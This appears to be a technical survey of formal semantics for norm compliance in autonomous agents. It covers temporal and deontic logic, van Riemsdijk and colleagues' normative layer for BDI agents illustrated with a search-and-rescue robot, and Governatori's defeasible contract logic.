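# Formal semantics for agent reasoning about norm compliance

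## What a compliance check compares: plans, runs and norms

Formal semantics for norm compliance gives an exact mathematical meaning to rules of conduct for autonomous agents, which are programs and robots that choose their own actions. A norm here states what an agent must, must not or may do, and the agent can usually break it. Once a norm has an exact meaning, an agent can work out which of its plans obey it, and an engineer can sometimes prove that a whole program does. The field draws on temporal logic, which computer scientists use to specify how programs should behave, and on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), the central early figure in deontic logic was G. H. von Wright, with two works from 1951.

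*Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) describes a search-and-rescue robot. Working alone, it searches every room of a building and moves on according to its beliefs about which rooms it has surveyed. Its operators then put it in a team with several agents per building. The team has a norm that each robot must tell the other searchers when a room is surveyed before going to another, so that two robots don't search the same room. The team's structure and norms may be different at the next disaster, so a designer should not hard-wire this norm.

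The robot's own search routine contains no reporting, so the norm requires an action the robot would never have chosen, as well as ruling out some of what it would have done. Before the robot can tell whether its plan complies, somebody has to settle what a plan commits it to, what stretch of behaviour "before" covers, and what the robot should do if it has already left a room without reporting.

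### States, runs and plans

A state describes the situation at one moment. Here, it specifies which room the robot is in, which rooms are surveyed and which reports have gone out. An action leads from one state to another, though not every action is possible in every state. The states and the actions that connect them form a transition system. A run is one sequence of states and actions that the agent can produce. Many papers, including van Riemsdijk and colleagues', call this a "trace".

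For example, a robot in a two-room building can take three actions: *survey* the current room, *send* a report on it, and *go* to the next room. Here are two of its runs.

| Step | Run A | State afterwards | Run B | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Room 1, nothing surveyed | | Room 1, nothing surveyed |
| 1 | survey | Room 1 surveyed | survey | Room 1 surveyed |
| 2 | send | Room 1 surveyed and reported | go | In room 2, room 1 unreported |
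| 3 | go | In room 2 | survey | Both rooms surveyed, neither reported |
| 4 | survey | Both rooms surveyed, room 1 reported | | |

Run B is what the robot does when no norm applies. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call the set of transitions an agent would choose in that case its decision mechanism. This set is usually much smaller than the set of transitions the agent is capable of. This robot can send a report after step 1, but its decision mechanism does not include that transition. Run B breaks the norm at step 2, and a late report from room 2 would not undo the breach, since the norm concerns the order of events. Run A obeys the norm even though the robot never reports on room 2, because the robot never leaves that room and so no report on it is required.

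A plan is a sequence or tree of actions that an agent has selected or generated to reach a goal. A plan with branches can produce more than one run. For example, "Survey, then go if the door opens, otherwise send and wait" produces one run if the door opens and another if it sticks, and only the second complies with the norm. Whether the plan complies depends on what determines the branch. If the robot chooses it, one compliant run might be enough, since the robot could choose the branch that leads to that run. If the branch depends on the door, every run has to comply. The robot can't use a definition of compliance that doesn't specify which runs have to comply in each case.

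Much of the literature concerns belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programmed with explicit beliefs, goals (desires) and adopted plans (intentions). Such an agent's state includes its beliefs, and "room 1 is surveyed" counts as true when it follows from them. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues assume for simplicity that the agent's state matches its environment. This is a large assumption for a robot in a collapsed building, since a false belief can let it pass its own check and still break the norm.

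Van Riemsdijk and colleagues explain why neither adding a norm to a BDI agent as another goal ("inform the others") nor adding it as another rule ("if you have surveyed a room, tell them") works well. Few agent programming languages allow goals with a complex temporal structure, so a goal to inform the others may lead to a report, but not necessarily before the robot leaves. With the extra rule, the robot also still has its rule for exploring the building, which makes it move on. If the exploration rule fires first, the report is unlikely to follow. The team wants to constrain the whole sequence, which requires a language whose statements are about runs.

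### Saying things about runs

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is such a language. It adds a handful of operators to ordinary true-or-false statements about states:

- *always p*: p is true in every state from now on. "The robot is in room 1 or room 2" is always true in both runs.
- *eventually p*: p is true now or in some later state. "Room 2 is surveyed" is eventually true in both runs, so a norm that asked only for a complete search could not separate them.
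- *next p*: p is true in the state after this one. At the start of either run, "room 1 is surveyed" is true next.
- *p until q*: q becomes true at some point, and p is true in every state before that. "No *go* until *send*" is true at the start of run A and false at the start of run B, where no *send* ever comes.

With these, van Riemsdijk and colleagues write the team's norm, in a slightly simplified form, as

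always ((in a room and that room is surveyed) → (*send* before *go*)),

where "*send* before *go*" abbreviates ¬(¬*send* until *go*), and ¬ means "not". Unpacked, the robot must not reach a *go* through a stretch of states that contains no *send*. A run obeys the norm when the formula is true of it from the first state. In run B the formula fails at the state after step 1, because *go* comes next and no *send* precedes it.

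The formula settles cases that the English sentence leaves open. A robot that surveys room 1 and then stands there forever without reporting satisfies the formula, because there is no *go* for the report to precede, though the team leader might not be happy with that robot. In another respect, the formula is stricter than the English. In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' execution mechanism, a state stores only the action just taken, so *send* is true immediately after the report and false again one action later. Suppose the robot surveys room 1, reports it, clears some rubble and then leaves. Hardly anyone on the team would call that a breach, but the formula is false because, after the clearing, the robot is still in a surveyed room and sends no further report before it goes.

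Turning the formula into rules that a robot can execute step by step is a separate job, which the next section takes up.

### Obligation and its breach

Norms are obligations (what an agent must do), prohibitions (what it must not do) or permissions (what it may do). In the traditional scheme, prohibition and permission can both be defined in terms of obligation. An act is forbidden if refraining from it is obligatory, and permitted if refraining from it is not obligatory. So the reporting norm could also be written as a prohibition on leaving a surveyed room unreported.

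A violation occurs when an agent fails to do what an obligation in force requires, or does what a prohibition rules out. A sanction is a penalty attached to a violation. It is useful to distinguish the two, because a robot can break a norm without anybody noticing. The logician Alan Ross Anderson linked them by definition. In his system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, something is obligatory when its absence necessarily implies a special constant, *s*. Anderson first read *s* as something like "the sanction has been invoked" or "there is a liability to sanction". On the first reading, a duty whose breach sometimes goes unpunished would not be a duty. The second avoids this problem, but "liable to a penalty" may just mean that a penalty would be permissible, and then the definition of obligation relies on permission.

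Standard deontic logic, the benchmark system in this field, interprets obligation through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Each world has a set of ideal (or "acceptable") worlds, in which everything obligatory at the original world is true. The formula O*p*, "it is obligatory that *p*", is true at a world when *p* is true in all its ideal worlds. *p* is permissible if it is true in at least one of them and impermissible if it is true in none. The actual world need not be among its own ideal worlds, so obligations can be violated. But every world must have at least one ideal world, so obligations cannot conflict. If O*p* and O¬*p* both held, *p* would have to be both true and false in the same ideal world. O*q* also follows from O(*p* → *q*) and O*p*, because *q* is true in any world where *p* and "if *p* then *q*" are both true.

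In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a small situation that this logic cannot represent:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. The third is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies when someone has broken another obligation.

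Here *g* means "Jones goes" and *t* means "Jones tells them". The word-for-word translation is O*g*, O(*g* → *t*), ¬*g* → O¬*t*, and ¬*g*. The first two formulas imply O*t*, and the last two imply O¬*t*. The logic does not allow Jones to be obliged both to tell them and not to tell them, so the translation is inconsistent.

One attempted repair gives sentences 2 and 3 the same form, which keeps the sentences consistent but makes them no longer independent. Suppose sentence 3 becomes O(¬*g* → ¬*t*). Jones goes in every ideal world, so "if he does not go, he does not tell" is true in all of them because its condition is false. Sentence 3 therefore follows from sentence 1. O(¬*g* → *t*) follows for the same reason, so the translation gives Jones no guidance once he has stayed at home. Suppose instead that sentence 2 becomes *g* → O*t*. Jones does not go, so this conditional is also true because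 its condition is false, and sentence 2 follows from sentence 4.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through a variant in which you promise to help a friend on Friday, and ought to apologise on Saturday if you do not. Allowing obligations to conflict removes the formal contradiction, but the logic still yields a dilemma about apologising that nobody finds in the original story. Worse, in this family of logics a single dilemma makes everything obligatory and everything forbidden, because two obligations can conflict only where there are no ideal worlds, and any statement is then trivially true in all of them. The logic also still implies, oddly, that you ought to keep your promise *and* apologise for not keeping it.

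The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that logicians now agree almost universally that sentences like the third need something beyond standard deontic logic. They disagree about what one may infer from a conditional obligation, "if *p*, then it ought to be that *q*". Some conclude that *q* is obligatory once *p* is a fact (factual detachment), others once *p* is itself obligatory (deontic detachment). Accepting both without restriction brings back the original problem with Jones. Factual detachment seems more useful for an agent that has to act, since a robot already standing in the corridor needs to know what to do from there. But it handles some cases awkwardly, such as James Forrester's example, "if Doe does kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently". If Doe is going to kill her, factual detachment gives him an obligation to kill her gently, which entails killing her.

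*On Chisholm's paradox* states the lesson many have drawn from it, that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can reach from this one, not on a perfect world. Ordering semantics applies this idea by ranking worlds from better to worse instead of sorting them into ideal and not ideal. It is now the orthodox account of conditionals about what we ought to do, and is commonly thought to escape the paradox. In *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, Won disputes that it does and offers another puzzle about contrary-to-duty obligations that ordering semantics does not handle well.

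Carmo and Jones separate what is ideally obligatory (keep the promise and do not apologise) from what is actually obligatory (apologise). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear which of the two should guide action, and suggests that they are the same kind of obligation, in force at different times. This objection partly applies to the robot. Before it leaves room 1, it ought to report and then go. If it leaves without reporting, it ought then to do whatever the team prescribes for that case. A run can represent both duties because it has a state for each moment. But someone still has to specify the second duty, because a formula that only becomes false at step 2 of run B does not contain it.

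### Adopting, obeying, detecting

Papers on "norm compliance" address different problems. An agent that joins a team has to recognise the team's norms and decide whether to adopt them. It may have reasons not to, for instance if constant reporting would drain a battery it needs for the search. After adopting a norm, the agent has to find behaviour that obeys it. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues address only this task. They assume that the agent has already decided to follow the norms, and they do not consider which norm it should break when no behaviour obeys them all. Detecting a breach is a separate problem, often handled by someone else, such as a coordinator who reads the robot's log.

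These tasks require different information, so a method that does one of them perfectly may not help with the others. The coordinator only has to check whether the norm is true of one run, or of the part that has happened so far. The robot has to choose among runs that haven't happened yet, and it doesn't fully control which one occurs. Deciding whether to adopt a norm requires knowing how much obeying it would interfere with the robot's goals, which the norm's formula doesn't specify.

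The compliance check also depends heavily on how one interprets the reporting norm. The norm may be a temporal formula that is true of some of the robot's runs and false of the rest. It may be a rule that holds unless an exception or a stronger rule overrides it, and that can prescribe a remedy for its own breach. For a planner that weighs alternatives, the norm can be a penalty that the robot incurs if it leaves without reporting, and that it weighs against the benefit of leaving sooner. The norm may also be an institutional rule that the team enforces by monitoring its members and either punishing unreported departures or making them impossible.

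## Norms as temporal formulas over an agent's runs

The reporting formula separates runs that obey the norm from runs that break it. A robot in the middle of a search also has to pick its next action so that its run obeys the norm. Birna van Riemsdijk, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Koen Hindriks designed a procedure for this in 2013. In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (2015), they changed how norms can add actions to an agent's behaviour and worked out when an agent can go on obeying its norms forever.

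### A layer around the agent's program

Encoding a norm to report as a goal or rule is unreliable because the order in which a BDI agent takes up its goals and rules depends on details of its program. Storing the norm as a belief affects behaviour only if some rule in the program uses that belief. Rewriting the program around the norms requires the designer to know them in advance, and they can differ between sites. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues point out that a rescue robot might have to move rubble under human supervision at one site and work alone at the next.

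The robot could also set its program aside and plan from scratch with the norms as an input, which a later section covers. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues object that not every agent is a planner, and that planning assumes a finite horizon, whereas their norms apply for as long as the agent runs. An earlier technique by Meneguzzi and Luck stays closer to the agent's own program, adding plans that fulfil obligations and suppressing plans that would break prohibitions. But the technique has no formal semantics, so they could prove nothing about how far their agents comply.

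Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave the program alone and put a layer around it. This gives three layers in all:

- The *transition function* T gives the state that results from taking an action in a state, and is undefined where the action is impossible. It covers everything the robot is able to do.
- The *decision mechanism* Dec, as before, contains only the transitions in T that the robot's program would choose without norms.
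- The *normative semantics* determines which transitions the robot may make under a given set of norms. It can block a transition that is in Dec, and it can add one that is in T but not in Dec.

Dec is only a set of transitions, so the layer works with any agent programming language that yields such a set. However, the layer has no access to the reasons behind a choice. If a norm blocks the robot's preferred move, the layer cannot determine from Dec which other move would serve the same goal.

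### From a formula to rules for the next step

The robot needs the norm in a form that it can check one step at a time. Fisher, Dixon and Peim describe such a form, separated normal form, in *Clausal Temporal Resolution*. It breaks an LTL formula into simple if-then rules about the start of a run, the next state, or some later state. They use it for automatic theorem proving, but the rules are also suited to execution. In *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework*, Fisher runs a set of these rules as a program that builds a sequence, state by state, in which every rule is true. This is called executable temporal logic. The normative layer uses the same idea, and Dec supplies most of the actions.

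The norm language has two kinds of rule. A present-time rule constrains a single state, and a step rule links a state to the one after it. The reporting norm becomes two of each, where an action's name is true in a state if it was the last action taken:

- Present time: in a surveyed room → not *go*
- Present time: in a surveyed room → (*waiting* or *send*)
- Step: *waiting* → next (not *go*)
- Step: *waiting* → next (*waiting* or *send*)

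*Waiting* is an auxiliary atom, a true-or-false marker that the translation introduces to record that the robot still has to send a report, not to describe anything in the building. It stays true until the robot sends one, and while it is true the robot is not allowed to leave.

The translation produces the atom *Waiting* mechanically. The norm's "*send* before *go*" was short for ¬(¬*send* until *go*), which by a standard equivalence is the same as "not *go*, unless *send* and not *go*". "*p* unless *q*" means that *p* stays true until *q* becomes true, or forever if *q* never does. It holds now exactly when either *q* is true now, or *p* is true now and "*p* unless *q*" holds in the next state. *Waiting* stands for the "unless" condition that remains, which lets a simple rule carry it from one state to the next.

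Fisher and colleagues prove that the translation preserves satisfiability, meaning that some run makes the formula true exactly when some run makes the rules true. Any run that makes the rules true also makes the original formula true, but a run that makes the formula true may need suitable values for the new atoms before it makes the rules true. Someone or some mechanism has to choose these values, which causes a difficulty later.

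A present-time rule also causes a problem if the robot has only one *go* action, because a robot that walks into an already surveyed room is then in a surveyed room with *go* as its last action, and so breaks the rule by arriving. The full formula in the 2013 paper avoids this because it has variables for the current room and the new room, and stands for one formula per combination. Leaving room 1 for room 2 and leaving room 2 for room 1 are then different actions under different copies of the rules, each with its own *waiting* atom. A ten-room building needs ninety copies for each teammate who must receive the reports.

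### Choosing the next action

The semantics extends the robot's state to record which auxiliary atoms are true and which action came last. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues then give two rules for moving from one extended state to the next.

- *Norm-constrained decision rule*: the robot may take a transition in Dec if the step satisfies every norm.
- *Action insertion rule*: if no transition in Dec satisfies every norm, the robot may take any transition in T that does.

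Here is the search robot in its two-room building under these rules. *Wait* is an extra action that changes neither the building nor the robot.

| Step | Program proposes | Norms | Robot does | Situation afterwards | *Waiting* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | Room 1, nothing surveyed | false |
| 1 | survey | allow it | survey | Room 1 surveyed | true |
| 2 | go to room 2 | forbid it | send (inserted) | Room 1 surveyed and reported | false |
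| 3 | go to room 2 | allow it | go to room 2 | In room 2 | false |
| 4 | survey | allow it | survey | Both rooms surveyed, room 2 unreported | true |
| 5 | nothing, as the search is over | | wait (inserted) | Unchanged | true |

After step 1 the robot is in a surveyed room and its last action was not *send*, so *waiting* must be true. This forbids the move, which is the only action Dec returns next, so the insertion rule applies, and *send* is one of the actions it permits. The robot sends the report, which makes *waiting* false, and leaves at step 3. If the robot had cleared rubble between the report and the move, *waiting* would have become true again, which is how the rules produce the repeated report described earlier.

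The table sets *waiting* to false wherever the rules allow either value, though the 2015 definitions do not require this. After step 2, when the robot has just reported, the state would also satisfy all four rules if *waiting* were still true. The robot would then have to report again before leaving.

At step 2, the robot could also have cleared rubble or waited instead of performing *send*, since both satisfy the norms there. The semantics even admits a run in which the robot surveys room 1 and then stands in it forever. The two transition rules define a set of permitted runs, and anyone who builds the robot still has to decide which of the permitted insertions it prefers.

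### What changed after 2013

Under the 2013 semantics, the robot would have sent the report at step 2 without any such decision. The robot could insert an action only if an applicable step rule listed that action as one to perform. At step 2 the only such action was *send*, and the semantics had no *wait* action, so the robot had to send.

The restriction causes trouble with plain prohibitions. Suppose a norm forbids entering a smoke-filled corridor, and the robot's program offers no other move. The norm rules out that move but doesn't specify another action. Under the 2013 rules, the robot then has nothing to insert and its run ends, even though it could have turned back or stood still without breaking any norm. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues therefore require what they call preservation of norm compliance, which means that if T contains a compliant step, the semantics must contain one too.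 Allowing the robot to insert any compliant action achieves this.

In exchange, the 2015 semantics loses a property of the 2013 version, which reproduces the agent's original behaviour exactly when there are no norms. The 2015 semantics reproduces it only up to the point where the program would have finished. After that, Dec is empty, the insertion rule applies, and the robot may perform any action it is capable of, as at step 5 of the table. It could start wandering about after its work is done, which would be a nuisance. The paper mentions the obvious fix of allowing only *wait* when the program has no actions left, but omits it for simplicity.

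The order of preference also changed. In 2013 the robot could insert an action named by a norm even when its program had a compliant proposal, so it had a choice of strategy. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe a lazy strategy, which follows the program as long as possible and leaves the norm's actions to the last moment, and a greedy one, which performs them as soon as it can. They note that a lazy agent may have to do two things at once, or may no longer be able to do what the norm requires, while a greedy agent may reach a state where the norms block an action it could have taken by waiting. The 2015 insertion rule applies only when Dec has no compliant proposal, so it builds in the lazy order.

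### Waiting and stopping

*Wait* leaves the agent's state unchanged, but the auxiliary atoms can change while it happens, which lets time pass for the norms. For example, a robot might have *send* as its only ordinary action. When the atom *hold* is true, the robot must not send in the next step. A busy radio channel makes another atom, *due*, true in the next state, and when *due* is true, the robot must send in the next step. Suppose the channel is now busy and *hold* is true. Without *wait*, the robot has no compliant step, because the norms forbid its only action. With *wait*, the robot can comply by waiting one step, during which *hold* lapses and *due* becomes true, and then sending.

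When no compliant step exists, the semantics adds a *stop* step to the run and repeats it forever. *Stop* changes neither the agent's state nor the auxiliary atoms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that a step is a *stop* exactly when it fails to satisfy the norms. This holds because norms can name only ordinary actions, so if keeping the same state and atoms had satisfied them, *wait* would have been available and the run would not have stopped.

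A robot that refrains from entering a smoke-filled corridor looks the same to an observer as one that freezes because its norms require it both to leave and to stay. The first is obeying its norms, which allow it to do nothing, but the second has failed to obey at least one of its norms. The 2013 semantics, in which runs could end, could not mark this failure within the run itself.

### Weak and strong compliance

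A run complies weakly with a set of norms if every step in it other than *stop* satisfies them, and an agent complies weakly if all its runs do. Under the two transition rules, every agent complies weakly with every set of norms, because the rules generate only compliant steps. This property is easy to guarantee, and Van Riemsdijk and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that a semantics in which no agent ever moved would also have it. The accompanying result that an agent without norms keeps its original behaviour gives the guarantee some value, because it rules out a layer that stops every agent. However, a care robot with two clashing orders can still halt, obey neither, and count as weakly compliant.

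An agent meets the stricter notion, strong compliance, if it has at least one run and every step of every run, including any *stop*, satisfies the norms. An agent has no runs if every possible starting state already breaks a present-time rule. Since a *stop* never satisfies the norms, a strongly compliant agent never stops. The 2013 paper used the same name for a looser notion, which allowed a run to end as long as no action required by the norms was in conflict at the end. The robot that froze in front of the smoke would have complied strongly under that definition.

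Van Riemsdijk and colleagues state two theorems about strong compliance. One concerns whether any agent at all could comply with a given set of norms. They write down a single LTL formula that combines the norms with some facts about how agents act:

- before the run begins, the agent has performed no action;
- it performs at most one action at a time;
- after the start it always performs some action, if only *wait*;
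- *wait* leaves the facts about the world as they were;
- every norm is true in every state.

According to the theorem, this formula is satisfiable exactly when some agent strongly complies with the norms. A theorem prover can therefore check whether such an agent exists, and Fisher and colleagues built their method for rules of this form. The test is weak, however, because any agent will do, whatever it is able to do and wherever it starts. For example, if one norm requires a robot to leave whenever smoke appears and another requires it to stay, the two norms pass the test because a robot that never meets smoke obeys both.

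The theorem also needs a repair. The paper only sketches its proof, which constructs the compliant agent from one run that satisfies the formula. But strong compliance requires *all* of the agent's runs to comply. The 2015 transition rules let any auxiliary atom be true as long as no rule is broken. In the radio example, nothing forces *hold* to lapse, and a run may begin with both *hold* and *due* true, so that the robot must both send and not send. Every agent has such a run, so no agent strongly complies with these rules, although a run in which the channel is never busy and both atoms stay false satisfies their formula. The 2013 semantics generated its auxiliary atoms from the rules that applied, and restoring that would fix this case. Where a rule offers a choice between atoms, the agent would also have to be able to choose the right one.

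The other theorem is about a particular agent, and it is the more useful of the two. It states that an agent strongly complies with its norms exactly when none of its runs contains a state in conflict. A conflict can take three forms:

- A *practical conflict* occurs when the norms require an action that the agent cannot perform, such as a report when the radio is dead.
- A *prohibition conflict* occurs when one norm requires an action that another forbids.
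- An *obligation conflict* occurs when the norms require two different actions in the same step.

An agent can often satisfy a norm in more than one way. At step 2 of the table, for example, the robot could either send or keep *waiting* true. The definition therefore covers all combinations of a next state, auxiliary atoms and constraints on the next action that would meet the norms. A state is in conflict when every combination that includes an action has one of the three problems.

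The proof shows why the insertion rule was loosened. If a state is not in conflict, T contains a compliant step from it. Because the semantics preserves norm compliance, it must then contain a compliant step too, so the run doesn't stop there. That inference fails under the 2013 rule, as the robot in front of the smoke shows. Applying the theorem to a real agent means searching every state it can reach under its norms, including the values of the auxiliary atoms, which is a substantial task for a large program.

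### Norms that any agent can obey

Some sets of norms can never produce a conflict, so an agent can adopt them without searching for one. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues identify three such sets.

A set of norms is safe if it contains only prohibitions on the next action, of the form "if *p*, then next not *a*". The agent can comply with any number of these by waiting, since no norm can forbid waiting.

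A set of obligations of the form "if *p*, then next *a*", where *a* is the agent's next action, is safe if the agent can perform *a* whenever *p* is true (ought implies can) and no two of the norms apply in the same state. The agent then has at most one duty at any moment and can fulfil it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because an agent might also comply by never entering a state where an impossible duty applies.

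Finally, sets of "before" norms are safe, including the reporting norm. Such a norm forbids the later action until the earlier one has happened but sets no time for either, so the agent can always put off both. As the paper notes, the robot with a dead radio can never report, but it can strongly comply by waiting in room 1 for the whole run. If the robot must also leave eventually, the guarantee requires further assumptions about what it can do.

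Strong compliance therefore does not imply that the search gets done. In two of the three classes, safety holds because the agent may always do nothing. An incident commander would probably rather learn that a robot can't report from the basement than have it comply perfectly there. Both papers leave the effect of norms on achieving goals to future work.

Safe sets of norms may not remain safe when combined. Prohibitions and "before" norms can be combined safely, since an agent can satisfy them all by waiting. Adding a single obligation to act next can make the combination unsafe, because waiting no longer satisfies every norm.

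### A compliant step into a dead end

Suppose the team adds a norm that a robot with a low battery must go to the charger next. Because the charger is reachable from every room, this norm is a safe obligation on its own. The reporting norm is also safe, and it applies whether the robot leaves for the charger or for another room. The robot is now in room 1, which nobody has surveyed. Its battery is one unit above low, and surveying a room uses one unit.

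The robot's program proposes surveying the room, and no norm forbids this, so the robot does it. Now the room is surveyed, no report has gone out, and the battery is low. The charger norm requires the robot to go to the charger next, but the reporting norm forbids it to leave before sending a report. Reporting first would break the charger norm, so the robot is in a prohibition conflict and stops. But one step earlier, it could have complied with every norm by charging its battery, coming back, surveying the room with a unit of charge to spare, reporting and then leaving.

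The semantics does not let the robot take that better route. The robot may insert a trip to the charger only when its program proposes no compliant action, and surveying was compliant. The 2013 rules lead to the same outcome, because the charger norm does not apply until the battery is low, when it is already too late. So the robot complies weakly but not strongly, because of a step that satisfied every norm at the time.

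Van Riemsdijk and colleagues chose this limitation deliberately. Their semantics is local, meaning that it considers only the current state, because looking ahead takes more computation, and they accept that it cannot always prevent conflicts. One alternative is Fisher's execution method, which backtracks to an earlier choice and tries another when it finds a contradiction. That works for a program that is still building its model, but a robot that has already drained its battery can't go back. It would have to search in a model of the building before acting.

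Looking two steps ahead is enough for the battery, but other systems can require a longer lookahead. In *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, Alechina, Bulling and colleagues (2015) study guards, which are functions that take the history so far and return the next states that remain open. A good guard prevents every violation, allows all compliant behaviour and always leaves the system a next state. One of their examples is a system with two branches. One branch is safe forever, while the other looks just as good until its third step, where every continuation leads to a violation, so a guard has to close off that branch at the first step.

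For norms that only forbid certain states, a guard needs a lookahead of just one step, provided someone has already listed the states to avoid. Alechina and colleagues show that, for some LTL norms, no guard works with a lookahead shorter than the longest path through the system that never repeats a state. They also assume the guard has a complete finite model of the system's possible behaviour, which a rescue robot in a damaged building is unlikely to have. Local checking is therefore a reasonable engineering choice for such a robot, but it guarantees compliance only for the next step.

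Checking could also start earlier. Van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser (2015), in *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners*, argue that an assistant for everyday life should determine whether it can comply with a norm before adopting it, and say so if it cannot guarantee compliance. They also want it to anticipate violations, so that people have time to act. The search robot, on receiving the charger norm, would tell the team leader that it conflicts with the reporting norm if a survey leaves the battery low. The conflict theorem describes what such a check has to look for. The 2015 paper presents doing the check efficiently at run time as a challenge for other researchers.

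### Eventual duties, states and other agents

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues left rules with "eventually" out of the norm language because a single step can't settle whether an agent has satisfied one. A robot that must eventually report hasn't broken the rule after an hour of silence, or even after a day. Fisher's method handles such rules by keeping a list of everything that still has to become true and trying at each step to achieve as much of it as possible, oldest first. If the same state recurs with the same outstanding list, the method treats this as a failure and backtracks. Alechina and colleagues show that the difficulty extends to other methods. A guard can enforce an "eventually" norm by requiring the agent to reach the required state early, but this may also exclude runs that would have obeyed the norm later. In one two-state example, no guard can permit exactly the compliant runs,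 because the agent may delay for any finite number of steps but not forever, and no finite history shows whether it will delay forever.

A deadline avoids this problem. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) defines an obligation as a duty to carry out one action within a fixed number of time units after another is complete. Step rules can express a simple version of this with a chain of auxiliary atoms. For a report due within three steps, an atom *three left* leads to "*send* or *two left*" in the next state, *two left* leads to "*send* or *one left*", and *one left* leads to *send*. Under the lazy order of the 2015 rules, the robot may follow its program until only one step remains. If another obligation falls due in that step, the robot has an obligation conflict that sending the report earlier would have prevented.

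Norms in this language can also only oblige agents to perform actions, not to bring about states. A team can require a robot to send a message but can't require that the corridor be clear. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues explain that reaching a state may take several actions, each subject to norms. The agent would then need something like a plan, and the one-step check would no longer be enough. Their semantics also covers just one agent, even though the reporting norm exists only because the robot has teammates. It assumes that the agent's actions always have the results that T specifies.

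Later formalisms include several agents. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) applies norms to joint actions, which combine what all the agents do at one moment, and lets the norms in force change as the system moves between normative states. In the worst case, some objectives require exponentially many normative states. The paper treats norms as constraints that agents can't break, and leaves breakable norms with costs to future work. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) represents physical behaviour as trajectories through a space of states, and reduces checking, planning and executing norm-governed behaviour to constraint satisfaction, the problem of finding values that meet a list of conditions. Its experiments involve both humans and robots. Neither paper extends van Riemsdijk and colleagues' semantics in a way that preserves the conflict theorem.

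A smaller gap is that the 2015 paper does not specify how to update the semantics when an agent adopts a new norm. The semantics is for agents that take on norms while running, but the paper defines it for a fixed set. If the robot joins the team while standing in a room that it surveyed ten minutes ago, something has to make *waiting* true at that moment, or the robot could leave the room on its first step.

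The semantics also lacks contrary-to-duty reasoning, which the authors assign to a separate exception-handling component. The language can express some norms that look contrary-to-duty. In an example from Van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser, a child should not leave an area, and if the child does leave, a geofencing app must notify a parent immediately. The duty to notify is an ordinary step rule, because the breach is the child's and the app observes it as a fact. The team could also add a remedy for the robot's own breach, such as "if you have left a room unreported, report it from the corridor". But under this semantics, a robot that starts out in compliance either obeys or stops, so it never leaves a room unreported and never uses the remedy.

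## Norms as rules with exceptions and compensations

Laws and contracts often set out what somebody owes after breaking them, such as interest on a late payment. Guido Governatori and colleagues, who study whether business processes obey regulations, have built a semantics around these compensations.

Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that norms differ from other constraints because an agent can break one without creating a contradiction. A model of a water tank is inconsistent if it limits the level to two metres and also puts it at three. If a customer ought to have paid by Friday and hasn't, the description of the case is consistent, and the customer is in breach. If the customer then makes amends, Governatori counts the result as still legal, though less ideal than a case with no breach. Norms also have exceptions, because a permission can override a prohibition.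 He uses a fictional privacy act with these features to argue that LTL is a poor language for norms, an argument that a later section examines.

### Deriving an obligation when rules disagree

Governatori and colleagues write norms in Formal Contract Language (FCL), which combines a logic of obligations and their violation with defeasible logic, where new information can overturn a conclusion. Defeasible logic has four ingredients:

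- *Facts* describe the case, for example that an invoice has arrived.
- *Strict rules* have no exceptions: if the customer is a company, it is not a private consumer.
- *Defeasible rules*, written with ⇒, hold unless something defeats them. They can define a term or create an obligation. Governatori (2014), in *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes*, gives the example that a customer who has spent over 1,000 dollars is typically a premium customer.
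- The *superiority relation* is a list of pairs of rules, with the winner of each pair marked.

Suppose a contract for the sale of goods contains three defeasible rules:

- *Payment rule*: invoice received ⇒ obligatory to pay
- *Dispute rule*: invoice disputed ⇒ permitted not to pay
- *Arbitration rule*: arbitrator has rejected the dispute ⇒ obligatory to pay

The dispute rule is superior to the payment rule, and the arbitration rule is superior to the dispute rule.

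The logic derives the obligation to pay when three requirements are met. At least one rule for the obligation must apply, meaning that all its conditions hold. No strict rule may establish the opposite. Every rule that attacks the obligation, by forbidding payment or permitting non-payment, must fail. An attacking rule fails if one of its conditions can't be established, or if an applicable rule for the obligation is superior to it.

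When the invoice arrives, only the payment rule applies, and the customer must pay. If the customer disputes the invoice, the dispute rule attacks the obligation. The payment rule is too weak to defeat the dispute rule, so the obligation disappears and the customer may withhold payment. If the arbitrator then rejects the dispute, the arbitration rule defeats the dispute rule and the obligation returns. In classical logic, the dispute could not have removed the obligation, because extra premises never cancel a conclusion.

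If the contract's author had not ranked the dispute rule against the payment rule, neither rule would override the other, and the logic would derive neither the obligation to pay nor the permission not to pay.

The customer's failure to pay does not defeat the payment rule. Obligations differ in this way from ordinary defeasible conclusions, because seeing that a particular bird can't fly does defeat the conclusion that it flies. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, Van der Torre (2013) treats a failure to do what one normally ought to do as a violation, rather than an exception, unless a more specific obligation overrides the first. His motivation comes from legal reasoning, where criminals should have as few opportunities as possible to excuse a crime as an exceptional case.

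This kind of reasoning takes little computation. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) cites a proof that propositional defeasible logic, which has no variables, has linear complexity, so doubling the size of the rule set roughly doubles the computation. Checking a whole process takes far more, for reasons that have little to do with the rules.

### What is owed after a breach

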